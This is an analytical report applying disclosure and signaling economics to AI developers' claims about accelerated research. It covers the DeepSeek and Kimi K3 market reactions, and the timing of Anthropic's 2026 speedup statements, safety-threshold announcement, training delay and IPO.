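A developer may prefer silence even when audiences would believe its claim. In the mutual-discipline example, fast and slow developers each gain 4 more by telling the truth than by lying. But suppose investors respond to silence by betting on a high speedup, while regulators wait for better evidence. A silent fast developer then gains 10 from investors and avoids the loss of 6 from regulators, so it does 6 better than if it told the truth. A silent slow developer also gains 10 from investors, which is 10 more than it would get by telling the truth.

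This happens because the audiences respond to the same uncertainty in opposite ways. If both took silence as a sign of a high speedup, or both took it as a sign of a low one, the developer could always get the same response by speaking as by staying silent, so having a credible way to speak could not hurt it. Farrell and Gibbons argue that truthful talk should prevail in that case.

Investors often pay for a possibility, while regulators usually need grounds to act. If they respond to AI developers this way, the conflict between the two audiences that would make a speedup claim credible may also discourage developers from making one.

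### Ranges instead of figures

Newman and Sansing (1993), in *Disclosure Policies with Multiple Users*, study a firm that sends one unverified message to both a shareholder and a potential entrant. According to Rahman (2012), in *A Review of Firms' Voluntary Disclosure Decisions*, the shareholder wants to spread consumption evenly over two periods and so needs an accurate estimate of the firm's final dividend. The manager acts in the shareholder's interest, so the firm would tell the truth if only the shareholder received the message, but it also wants to keep the entrant out.

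If entry is so cheap that a rival will come in anyway, or so expensive that it never will, the firm gains nothing by lying and reports truthfully. If the cost is between those extremes and entry would be very damaging, the firm reports a range, because readers know it has a reason to distort an exact figure and would not trust one.

In a simple model of speedup claims, the true speedup is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 3. A rival builds a data center if it expects a speedup above 1.9. The developer loses 0.0625 if the rival builds, plus the square of any error in its investors' estimate of the speedup. In one equilibrium, developers with speedups above 2 give the exact figure, and the rest say only whether theirs is between 1 and 1.5 or between 1.5 and 2.

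A developer with a speedup of 1.85 would like to say so, but a developer at 2.05 would then claim 1.85 too. If the developer instead gives a range of 1.5 to 2, audiences expect 1.75, which keeps the rival out. A developer at exactly 2 is indifferent between giving that range and letting the rival enter. The range would mislead its investors by 0.25, and the square of that, 0.0625, equals what it would lose to the rival. If the rival could do only a quarter of the damage, the ranges could be half as wide. Newman and Sansing likewise find that messages that deter entry become more precise as deterrence becomes less valuable.

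Anthropic's August statement that its research had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2" resembles such a range. On this interpretation, the statement may have been vague because readers would not have trusted a more precise unverified claim, rather than because Anthropic was evasive or had poor data. But the model fits only partly, because in September Anthropic published estimates of 1.5 and 1.7, which are more precise than the model would allow. Anthropic also gave METR enough evidence to calculate the 1.97 figure, so it could have backed up a more precise statement in August.

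### How rivals can make a claim credible

Newman and Sansing's firm wants to inform one of its audiences correctly, but the firm in Gigler's *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures* (1994) has a reason to mislead both. It has to raise money by selling shares, so it wants investors to think demand for its product is high. It also wants its competitor to think demand is low, so that the competitor produces less. Neither would believe the firm in private, but a public statement can be credible because overstating demand would encourage the competitor to produce more, and understating it would reduce what investors pay for the shares.

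Suppose two firms sell the same product at no production cost. The price equals a demand level, either 12 or 9, minus their total output. One firm knows the demand level, must raise a fixed sum, and wants to maximize the profit that stays with its original shareholders. Its payoffs follow from the formulas Smith derives for Gigler's model.

| Capital needed | High demand: truth / lie | Low demand: truth / lie | Who would lie |
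|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.00 / 15.75 | 7.00 / 5.47 | The high-demand firm |
| 4 | 12.00 / 11.25 | 5.00 / 4.69 | Neither |
| 6 | 10.00 / 6.75 | 3.00 / 3.91 | The low-demand firm |

If a firm needs to raise 4, convincing investors that demand is high lets it sell 25% of its shares instead of 44%. Its original shareholders then keep a stake that is 35% larger, whether demand is actually high or low. However, the competitor's extra output reduces a high-demand firm's profit by 21% and a low-demand firm's by 31%. A high claim therefore does more harm to a firm that exaggerates, as mutual discipline requires.

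When demand can take any value in an interval, the firm cannot credibly reveal the exact value, only a range. Raghunandan (2015), in *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures (Gigler ’94)*, explains that the firm's statements can be informative when the capital it needs is neither too small nor too large. In the example, it must need between 3.4 and about 4.5. If it needs less, it cares too much about its competitor, and if it needs more, it cares too much about investors. When statements divide demand into only two ranges, needing more capital makes the statements of high-demand firms more precise and those of low-demand firms vaguer.

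Proprietary costs therefore make disclosure possible for Gigler's firm instead of discouraging it. If no competitor were listening, investors would ignore everything the firm said about demand.

Rivals probably don't deter exaggerated speedup claims this well. Leading developers are already confident that AI speeds up research, so another developer's exaggerated claim may not make them expand much. They also need a great deal of outside capital. Both conditions make the outcome in the last row of the table more likely, where the firm with worse news exaggerates and investors should discount what it says.

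### When the financing is the message

A company also reveals information through how it raises money. *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets* (Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein, 1988) studies an informed firm whose financing contract both investors and a competitor can see. *Signaling with Capital Structure Revisited* (Wanzenried, 2002) describes this model as one in which the firm issues debt and then competes with a rival that does not know the level of demand and adjusts its behavior after seeing the debt.

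A debt contract isn't cheap talk, since the firm has to repay the money, but it may still reveal nothing. Gertner and colleagues find that the reasonable equilibria are those that maximize the firm's expected gross profit, as calculated before it learns whether its news is good or bad. In these equilibria, firms with good and bad news often choose the same contract. The likely reason is that investors break even on average, so overpaying one type of firm offsets underpaying the other, and only the rival's response changes the firm's expected profit.

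The entry game from earlier shows when this happens. If the probability of the high state is 30%, a contract that reveals nothing keeps the rival out, and the firm expects to earn 65. Contracts that reveal the state would lower that to 53, because the rival would enter in the high state. If the probability is 70%, the rival enters unless it learns that the state is low, so contracts that reveal the state raise the firm's expected profit from 51 to 57. A large loan for a data center is therefore weak evidence of a developer's speedup if the developer expects that its rivals are watching and can still be persuaded.

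### Developers who call their own speedup dangerous

Some developers say that their research is accelerating and that this is dangerous. Amodei has argued for slowing AI development, and Anthropic announced in its amended prospectus that it had met its own safety threshold. Such statements might bring in regulators and unsettle customers, so a common view is that they are credible, because a company would be unlikely to invite that trouble over a risk it did not believe in. Anthropic has told investors that regulators have already used its disclosures as grounds for scrutiny, which suggests that at least some of the trouble is real.

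Critics think a warning may be an advertisement for the company, because a system powerful enough to be dangerous is presumably worth buying. They think it may also be an attempt to get rules that hurt competitors more than the company. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", a term for regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control.

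In the two-audience model, this dispute is about costs. Suppose again that a developer gains 10 from investors, customers and recruits who think its speedup is high.

| Effect of a high claim with regulators | Cost to a fast developer | Cost to a slow developer | Who gains by making the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties or lost trust for exaggeration | 6 | 14 | Only the fast one |
| The same scrutiny for everyone | 6 | 6 | Both |
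| A long pause | 14 | 6 | Only the slow one |
| Rules that hurt rivals more | −2 | −2 | Both |

The warning is credible evidence of a high speedup only in the first row. The common argument that a warning is credible because it harms the developer who gives it is therefore incomplete. Scrutiny that lowers every developer's payoff by 6 doesn't stop a developer with a low speedup from making the same claim. A pause is an even weaker guarantee of honesty, because it hurts a developer most when the claim is true. People who find the warnings credible need to show that a false alarm would hurt a developer more than a true one, for example because outsiders would later discover the exaggeration.

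The advertising view requires a slow developer's gain to exceed its cost, as in the second row. It also requires an audience that doesn't see through the advertisement. If investors knew that every developer would issue the same warning, they would ignore it, and the gain of 10 would disappear. But investors may be slow to discount unchecked claims, just as receivers without feedback in the Harvard experiment were slow to discount silence. A warning that serves as advertising can also be true, since a fast developer has the same reason to advertise.

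The capture view is right only if the developer gains more from regulation than it spends on compliance. Suppose a new law would cost a developer 6 but bring it 8 in business from burdened rivals, for a net gain of 2. If Congress passes nothing and regulators investigate only the developer that issued the warning, that developer loses 6. On average, it then comes out ahead only if the law has more than a 75% chance of passing. Given the president's opposition, a strong federal law looks much less likely than that. Unless the law would be far more valuable to the developer than in this example, the capture view can't fully explain the warning without the advertising view.

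Some of the proposed rules, such as outside testing and mandatory risk assessments, have large fixed costs, which a company with billions in revenue can afford more easily than a newcomer. That supports Sacks's charge, at least for newcomers trying to reach the frontier. Existing state laws fit the charge less well, because their heaviest duties apply only to the largest developers. A waiting period would apply first to the developer with the strongest model. If all developers had to wait equally long at the same level of capability, the leader would keep its lead over domestic rivals but lose ground to any foreign company the law didn't reach.

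A developer's actions are better evidence of its sincerity than its statements. Postponing the training of a new model is a smaller net sacrifice for a company that fears the model than for one that doesn't, because the fearful company also values the safety it gains. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is therefore some evidence that it believes its own warning, though not evidence of how large its speedup is. The evidence is weak if Anthropic gave up little by delaying. Its share price rose on the morning after the announcement, which suggests that even a company without such fears might have found the delay worthwhile.

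Comparing developers could help settle the dispute. If companies that are clearly behind issued the same warnings and suffered no harm when their claims proved exaggerated, the warnings would look more like advertising. If those companies stayed silent even though a warning would attract investors, their silence would suggest that false alarms hurt the companies that raise them. The dispute matters less for Anthropic's current pace, because METR's assessment provides an outside estimate based on internal data. It matters more for Anthropic's forecasts of future acceleration, because METR could not publish the details and nobody can yet check the forecasts against results.

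## How investors read news of faster or cheaper AI research

So far, this report has treated investors as a single audience whose gain, *I*(*x*), rises with the size of the speedup they believe in. But some investors own shares in a developer, some own shares in its rivals, and others own shares in chipmakers and data-center companies or lend to them. News of faster or cheaper research can raise the value of one of these holdings and lower the value of another.

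### How efficiency changes the demand for chips

Suppose a developer sells 100 results, such as finished coding tasks, at a price of 1 each. It spends 80 on compute and keeps 20 as profit. It then finds a method that halves the compute needed for each result, while the price of compute stays the same.

If only this developer has the method and it keeps its price the same, it sells as much as before but spends 40 on compute. Its profit triples and its suppliers lose half their sales to it. If every rival copies the method and competition halves the price, the outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly purchases respond to a change in price. With an elasticity of *e*, halving the price multiplies the number of results sold by 2^*e* and the compute used by 2^(*e* − 1).

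| Situation | Results sold | Spending on compute | Developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new method | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| One developer has it and keeps its price | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| All have it, elasticity 0.5 | 141 | 57 | 14 |
| All have it, elasticity 1.5 | 283 | 113 | 28 |

Cheaper AI results reduce demand for chips if the price elasticity of demand for those results is below 1, and increase it if the elasticity is above 1. The developer would rather keep the method to itself in either case, but a chipmaker facing an elasticity of 1.5 would want it to spread. The elasticity probably rises gradually, because customers need time to find new uses for cheaper AI. Chip demand could therefore fall at first and grow later.

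Faster research can affect chip demand differently from needing less compute for the same results. In Greenblatt's formula, which combines labor and compute, making researchers 2.8 times as productive makes research 1.8 times as fast with the same compute. An extra chip then adds 1.8 times as much research as before, so the developer should want more chips. A claim that AI makes researchers more productive is therefore good news for a chipmaker, while a claim that a developer needs half the compute may be bad news. A claim that research is going twice as fast can imply both, because research produces better algorithms, which can reduce the compute needed.

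### The DeepSeek selloff

The largest market reaction to news of cheaper AI came a week after January 20, 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. Taboga (2026) writes in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview.

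DeepSeek put the cost of training V3, the base model for R1, at $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Outside estimates for GPT-4 were about $79 million. DeepSeek published its figure with V3, before R1 appeared. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) dates V3's release to December 26, 2024. An even lower figure, $294,000 for R1's reinforcement learning stage, came out only after the selloff, so it cannot explain the drop.

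Investors had four full trading sessions to act on the release before the main fall on Monday, January 27. Taboga attributes the delay to the time adoption data and outside analyses took to circulate. By that Monday, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's US store. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) also places the peak of public attention on January 27, but that date is based partly on the market reaction, so it is not independent evidence.

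Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, fell just under 17%. Carew, Cooper and Banerjee of Reuters put the loss in market value at $592.7 billion, a one-day record for any company, while *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) gives a slightly lower figure. Hansen and Alpert's *AI Stock Rout* (2025) reports that other chipmakers and utilities also fell, but that a broad index of US shares lost only 1.45%.

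Shares in several companies that use or develop AI rose. By Taboga's figures, Meta gained 1.9%, Amazon 0.2% and the Chinese company Alibaba 2.9% between the closes of January 24 and January 27. This partly fits the idea that chip buyers gain from efficiency when chip sellers lose, but Alphabet fell 4.2% and Microsoft 2.1%, and both are also among the largest buyers.

Investors could verify only part of the news. Anyone could download R1 and test how well it worked and what it cost to run. But the training cost, which seems to have worried chip investors most, was DeepSeek's own figure. DeepSeek could have made that claim almost as easily if it were false, and later analyses questioned it.

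Investors who expected chip demand to recover relied on Jevons's paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, which happens when the elasticity of demand is above 1. On January 28 the analyst Dan Ives and colleagues called the selloff a "golden buying opportunity" (Fortune, 2025). By that afternoon Nvidia's shares had gained more than 6% but were still about 12% below their price before the selloff.

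Demand for chips did keep growing. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Weekly use of models through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, grew from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. By September 4, 2026, Nvidia was worth $5.55 trillion, nearly 60% more than before the selloff.

Taboga calls this "Jevons paradox in practice". Cheaper models did not cause chip demand to collapse, but the evidence doesn't show that efficiency caused the growth, because models also became more capable over the same period and AI agents used far more tokens per task. Without the efficiency gains, chip sales might have grown more slowly or faster.

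### What event studies find

An event study compares a share's return around an event with its expected return without the event, which researchers usually estimate from how the share moves with the market. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) does this for 29 frontier model releases and 36 other model releases. It measures how much more shares of companies with high AI exposure returned than shares of companies with low exposure.

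| Window, in trading days | Frontier releases | Other releases |
|---|---|---|
| Day before to day after | 1.09% | 0.29% |
| Release day and next day | 0.68% | 0.19% |
| Release day to fifth day after | 1.23% | 0.71% |

On average, new frontier models are good news for companies with high AI exposure. About 0.4 percentage points of the gain around frontier releases came the day before the release, perhaps because of leaks or previews. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* starts its windows 15 days before each release, which would catch earlier leaks but also includes more unrelated news.

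DeepSeek shows how much the choice of window matters. A window from the day before R1's release to the day after would have missed the selloff. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* therefore lists R1 twice in its calendar, once for its release and once for January 27, the date of "market recognition". That is reasonable for studying the selloff, but picking a date because prices moved on it makes a large effect almost certain.

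A rise in the average AI stock can hide differences between companies. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examined the stocks of 31 companies around February 24, 2026, when investors were debating how AI agents would affect businesses built on old software. Over three days, the eight vendors of services for such software had average abnormal returns close to zero, while the sixteen financial companies that depend on it did worse. Investors may have worried more about the cost of reorganizing than about lost software sales. The samples are small, and trading volume was about twice normal for both the vendors and the comparison group, so something broader was also affecting the market.

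A price change reflects only the part of the news that investors didn't expect. Suppose a chipmaker is worth 100 if automated research works and 80 if it doesn't, and investors think success is 90% likely. Its shares trade at 98, so proof of success raises them by only about 2%. If the shares normally move 3% a day, nobody could distinguish that rise from an ordinary day's movement, even though a fifth of the company's value depends on automation working. A fall of 17% is clearly more than ordinary noise, but nobody can tell from its size alone which news caused it or whether investors were right.

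### Why shares moved apart in 2026

When the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, the Nasdaq 100 fell 3.1% between the closes of July 15 and 17, almost exactly as much as it had after DeepSeek. But the losses fell on different companies. By Taboga's figures, Nvidia lost 4.6%, while the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax lost 35.1% and 17.1%.

Taboga's explanation is that R1 was a sign that AI needed fewer chips, whereas K3 mainly added another strong competitor, at about half the price per token of OpenAI's leading model. The most exposed companies were those that sold similar models and had no other large business. Taboga treats this as an interpretation because earnings reports, a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran also affected prices.

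Chip stocks fell after Amodei's September essay called for AI development to slow down, which suggests that investors did not expect faster AI research to reduce the need for chips. On the first trading day after the essay, Nvidia fell 3.36%, losing $176.6 billion in market value, and the chip-equipment maker ASML fell 7.25%, according to 郑 (2026), in *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元*. A strategist at Barclays said people were asking whether capital spending would fall or grow more slowly. SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell 10%, according to a CNBC report cited in 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026).

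This suggests that investors see faster AI progress as good for chip demand. The evidence is imperfect because Nvidia had already fallen about 5% over the previous four sessions, and several researchers had warned about AI risk in the days before the essay. Investors may also have been reacting to the chance of new regulation.

METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace should have been a better test, but it came out on November 5, the day shares tied to AI data centers fell in what AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) describes as a wipeout. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-center construction. Anthropic's shares were not yet trading, so they could not react to the estimate or to the company's November 10 announcement that it had met its safety threshold.

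After Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, they often moved differently from chip shares.

| Date | Anthropic | Chip and infrastructure shares | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 20 | Down | Nvidia down 14% | Turmoil around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang |
| November 23 | Down | Nvidia up | Huang's return |
| November 24 | Down sharply | Nvidia down sharply | Renewed doubts about the AI boom |
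| November 25 | Up | Infrastructure shares down | Continued selling of infrastructure shares |
| November 27 | Up 10.98% | SK Hynix up 7.5% | A broad market rally |

Nvidia lost 47.5% between October 6 and November 20, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026). If Nvidia was worth about as much in early October as in mid-September, this left it worth roughly $2.7 trillion, slightly less than after the DeepSeek selloff. On November 23, Huang's return helped Nvidia recover some of that loss but became a problem for Anthropic (*Anthropic-Aktie trotz KI-Rally im Minus*, 2026). Both fell the next day (CNA, *Nvidia, Anthropic end sharply lower as AI selloff resumes*, 2026), then moved in opposite directions again on November 25 (Deutscher, *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher*, 2026). News about Nvidia's management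 probably explains some of these moves better than anything about the speed of research.

The fall on December 4 also had several causes. Nvidia's shares lost 7.81% after a report that it would miss a filing deadline, one day after senators questioned Huang about the suspected diversion of its chips. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) also reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearly 20% below its internal target and that Oracle's shares hit their lowest price in more than three years. Most shares outside technology rose. AP's *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026) reported that investors doubted whether AI would earn enough to justify spending on chips and data centers. A high speedup figure would not have settled that doubt, because a developer can improve its models quickly and still have too few paying customers.

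### The reaction to Anthropic's training delay

On November 30, the day Amodei announced the training delay, Anthropic's shares closed up 15.86% at $106.45. 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, reports that the rise added $190 billion to Anthropic's value, bringing it to $1.42 trillion. The Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45%, so Anthropic beat it by about 14.4 percentage points. That gap measures investors' reaction to everything they learned that day and doesn't isolate the effect of the delay.

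News about encryption may have mattered more. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that rumors had circulated over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI against encryption. Reuters then reported on Monday that the company planned an announcement on post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, considers this a particularly important cause of the rise. The cybersecurity companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike gained 10.1% and 8.3% that day, and a training delay gives investors little reason to buy their shares.

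Anthropic's shares were also already recovering. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) reported that they had fallen into the $70s, below the $83 offering price, before gaining 10.98% on November 27. That gain was almost 9 percentage points larger than the Nasdaq's and came before anyone outside Anthropic was supposed to know about the delay.

Nolan says the shares opened roughly 7% higher on Monday, so about half of the day's gain came later, when the delay was already public. The shares had traded for only six sessions before the announcement, too few to estimate their normal price movements. Comparing minute-by-minute prices with the times of Amodei's essay and the Reuters report could better separate the two causes.

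정 mentions bargain hunting and the view that stronger safety measures had made Anthropic more trustworthy. Investors may just as well have ignored the delay, or disliked it but cared more about encryption. A large negative reaction seems unlikely, but the day's gain does not show that investors reward a developer for slowing down.

The moves in other companies' shares are inconclusive. The main index of chip shares rose 2.74%, so chip investors did not respond as they had in September. But a six-week delay at one company threatens chip demand much less than an industry-wide slowdown. Alphabet rose 7.35%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026). It could have gained because it competes with Anthropic or because it owns shares in Anthropic, but analysts at Jefferies had also just praised Alphabet's newest model.

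### Suppliers and lenders as investors

Like Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft sell computing power and have invested in AI developers. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and OpenAI, and Microsoft in OpenAI. Suppose a cloud company owns 10% of a developer, and news of more efficient research raises the developer's value by 100, so the stake gains 10. If the same news lowers the value of the cloud company's computing business by 15, the company loses 5 overall, and one of the developer's own shareholders would have preferred a lower figure for the speedup. If the elasticity is above 1, the computing business may gain as well.

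Lenders have even less reason than shareholders to welcome news of faster or cheaper AI research. Suppose a developer has borrowed 90 to buy chips worth 100, pledged as collateral. If its new method spreads and lowers the price of chips by 20%, the collateral is worth 80 and no longer covers the debt. Shareholders still gain if the method adds more than 20 to the value of the rest of the business. The lender can never get back more than it is owed, so it gains only if the method makes repayment more likely, and it may charge more for the next loan. A developer with a long fixed-price contract for compute has a similar problem, because rivals that waited can buy the same capacity for less.

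In the payoff formula, *I*(*x*) may therefore stop rising, or fall, as the believed speedup increases. A developer that depends on borrowed money could have reason to withhold a high figure even if it had no rivals or regulators to fear. It could also stress its researchers' higher productivity and say little about needing less compute.

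## When claims are made around funding rounds and public offerings

Investors' beliefs about a developer matter most when it sells new shares, because a higher price then brings in more cash. A speedup claim made just before a sale can increase the amount raised immediately. Any harm to the developer usually comes later, since rivals need time to build capacity and legislatures need time to pass laws.

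Suppose a claim brings in an extra 100 if investors have heard it when they buy. It also costs the developer 70 two years after the claim, when a rival has expanded, and 50 after three years, when new rules take effect. These costs total 120, but at a discount rate of 10% a year they are worth 95.4 on the day of the claim. A developer that makes the claim on the day of the sale therefore gains 4.6. If it makes the same claim a year earlier, the 100 is worth 90.9 on the day of the claim, and the developer loses 4.5.

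New shareholders also bear part of the later costs. If they buy 10% of the company without foreseeing those costs, the existing owners pay only 90% of them and gain 14.1. Buyers who foresee the costs will offer less. They may also distrust a claim that appears just before a sale, because nobody has had time to check it.

Regulatory problems can arise before a company sells its shares. On June 16, 2026, two weeks after Anthropic submitted its draft prospectus, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) identified the problem as the government's power to shut the company down.

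### How a public offering changes the incentives

In a private round, a few large investors can inspect a developer's data under a confidentiality agreement. In a public offering, anyone, including rivals and regulators, can read the prospectus. US law limits what else the company may say to attract buyers, and breaking these limits is called gun-jumping.

| Phase | What the company may do | Anthropic's dates in 2026 |
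|---|---|---|
| Before the public filing | Make no general offers, written or oral | Until October 26 |
| Between filing and approval | Hold road shows (presentations to investors) and make written offers through a prospectus, but sell nothing | October 26 to November 18 |
| After approval | Sell shares, with a duty to deliver the prospectus for 25 days after listing | From November 18 |

Financial Samurai's *The IPO Quiet Period Explained* says the first phase of the quiet period is the strictest. Submitting a confidential draft doesn't end that phase. But companies may privately sound out certain large investors, which Winston & Strawn's *What Is the Cooling-Off Period for an IPO?* calls "testing the waters".

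Rules on securities offers could cover speedup claims because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) interprets "offer" broadly. According to Securities Lawyer 101 (2026), even upbeat remarks about how fast a company is growing can count as an offer. But SEC Rule 169 protects factual business information that a company regularly publishes for customers and others, rather than for investors. A developer that has published speedup figures for years can therefore continue more safely than one that starts shortly before an offering.

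In practice, companies have some room for promotion. The Information reported that SpaceX, which went public in June 2026, used its prospectus to describe its potential market as the largest "in human history". The publication also suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic might follow SpaceX's example. SEC chair Atkins called the gun-jumping rules a "spider web" in *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Revitalizing Public Markets* and proposed considerable reforms.

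A prospectus carries stricter liability for false statements and omissions than an interview does. This discourages exaggeration, so investors should trust a speedup figure more when it appears in a prospectus.

### Anthropic's path to its offering

On March 27, Bloomberg's *Claude AI Maker Anthropic Considers IPO as Soon as October* (2026) reported early talks with banks. Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors on May 28, at a valuation of $965 billion. On June 1, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus. The announcement was two short paragraphs long and did not give a price or number of shares.

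Large investors received information before the public did. Wiredesk's *Anthropic files confidential S-1 for IPO, plans super-voting shares to shield founders* (2026) mentions August investor briefings at which the finance chief would not commit to a valuation. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*, writes that much of the main financial data emerged through leaked drafts and an investor day before the October 26 filing. In the payoff formula, such meetings let a developer influence investors' belief, *x*_I, without immediately changing what rivals and regulators believe.

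The offering's timetable explains some of the dates on which Anthropic discussed its speed. On November 2 it filed its first amendment, in which it warned that it might soon meet its safety threshold. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, explains that Anthropic filed the amendment mainly to add third-quarter results. Those results included an operating loss, so the amendment was not purely promotional.

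Anthropic declared the threshold met in its second amendment, on November 10. Under the rules described in Linklaters' *SEC expands confidential submission options for registration statements*, a company must file publicly at least 15 days before a road show. November 10 was 15 days after Anthropic's public filing, so it was the earliest day a road show could begin. A company about to present itself to investors has a good legal reason to update its prospectus.

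Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share on November 18, and trading began the next day. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that the expected range had been $70 to $78 and that the company had increased the offer from 825 million to 980 million shares. Anthropic received about $91.6 billion before fees, including its proceeds from an extra 147 million shares that the underwriters had an option to buy (Anthropic, 2026).

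At that size, each 1% increase in the share price was worth about $0.9 billion to Anthropic. Setting the final price $9 above the middle of the range brought in about $9.9 billion more. Even a small effect on the price would therefore have made a speedup claim very valuable.

The high price doesn't show that any claim had such an effect. *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* (Ingram, 2026) cites a CNBC report of nearly $500 billion in orders, about six times the value of the shares on offer. However, investors often order more than they want when they expect to receive only a fraction. The price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares that employees and others could still acquire. Parekh had reported in late October that investors were discussing $1.5 to $1.7 trillion, down from earlier talk of $2 trillion. METR's estimate and the threshold announcement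 came after that report, and the final value was at the bottom of the range. The estimate and announcement might still have helped, because other AI shares were falling at the time.

Some of the buyers were also suppliers and rivals. In a private sale alongside the offering, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other technology companies bought about $26 billion of shares at the same price of $83 each.

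### Claims and financing dates side by side

The table pairs prominent claims about faster or automated AI research with the nearest known financing step.

| Date | Claim | Financing step | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 10, 2025 | Anthropic: AI may write 90% of code in three to six months | $3.5 billion round, March 3 | 7 days after |
| May 14, 2025 | Google DeepMind: its AlphaEvolve system cut Gemini's training time by 1% | None needed | None |
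| October 28, 2025 | OpenAI: aims for an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028 | Corporate restructuring | Same day |
| January 2026 | Ricursive Intelligence: AI will design better chips for AI | $300 million round | Same time |
| February 5, 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-5.3-Codex helped create itself | $110 billion round, February 27 | 22 days before |
| June 5, 2026 | Anthropic: engineers ship 8 times as much code | Draft prospectus, June 1 | 4 days after |
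| August 14, 2026 | Anthropic: acceleration by "less than a factor of 2" | Public filing, October 26 | 73 days before |
| September 1, 2026 | Anthropic: new model "in line with current trends" | Public filing | 55 days before |
| September 12, 2026 | Anthropic: AI increasingly builds the next AI | Public filing | 44 days before |
| Late September 2026 | Anthropic: at least 1.5 times as fast | Public filing | About a month before |
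| November 2 and 10, 2026 | Anthropic: may soon meet its threshold, then has met it | Amended prospectus | Same document |
| November 9, 2026 | Anthropic: new model has probably not met the threshold | Second amendment, November 10 | 1 day before |
| November 19, 2026 | Anthropic: could drive at 200 miles an hour instead of 60 | First day of trading | Same day |

The June claim has attracted the most suspicion. The State of Brand noted that Anthropic published it four days after submitting its draft. Besides the eightfold increase in code, Anthropic reported that Claude's success rate on open-ended coding problems had risen by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. On a test in which Claude optimizes training code, the speedup had grown from about 3 times to about 52 times in roughly a year. The 52 measures only how much faster one kind of program runs, though a reader could easily mistake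 it for a measure of research speed.

Anthropic's claim came at an odd time if it was meant to impress buyers, because investors in the $65 billion round had committed their money eight days earlier and the public could not buy shares for another five months. But banks and large investors were beginning to form a view of the company in June, and their first impressions may last.

The November 19 remark was also badly timed for a sales pitch. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, reports that Amodei compared the recent pace of AI progress to a car that can go 200 miles an hour when its driver is used to 60, and said Anthropic might choose to drive at 90. Taken literally, those speeds imply a possible speedup of 3.3 times and an actual one of 1.5 times, though Amodei offered them as an analogy. Anthropic had fixed its share price the evening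 before, so a strong first day could at most have encouraged the underwriters to use their option, which was worth about $12 billion.

### Start-ups that sell the promise itself

A start-up that plans to automate AI development often has no revenue or released product, so its claim about the future is most of what it can offer investors. Ricursive Intelligence, founded by two former Google researchers, raised $300 million at a $4 billion valuation about two months after it launched. It automates chip design, one part of AI development, and expects each generation of chips to help train a better chip-designing AI.

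Such a company has little to lose with regulators, and large rivals may ignore it. That leaves investors as the only audience, and little discourages the company from exaggerating to them, so they have little reason to believe claims they can't verify. They can instead rely on evidence they can check, such as the founders' earlier work and private demonstrations.

Investors could have accepted the $4 billion valuation without believing the promise. Ignoring later share sales and the wait for returns, a 4% chance of owning a company worth $100 billion is worth $4 billion. It is also hard to learn much from the timing of start-ups' claims, because start-ups usually announce their purpose and funding together, even when the founders are completely sincere.

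### How many claims would fall near a sale by chance

Companies that publish constantly and raise money often will make many claims near a financing date by chance. Between May 28 and November 20, 2026, Anthropic closed a private round, submitted a draft, filed publicly, amended the filing twice, set its price, began trading and closed the offering. One third of the days in that period (59 of 177) fell within two weeks of at least one of these steps, and 51% fell within 30 days.

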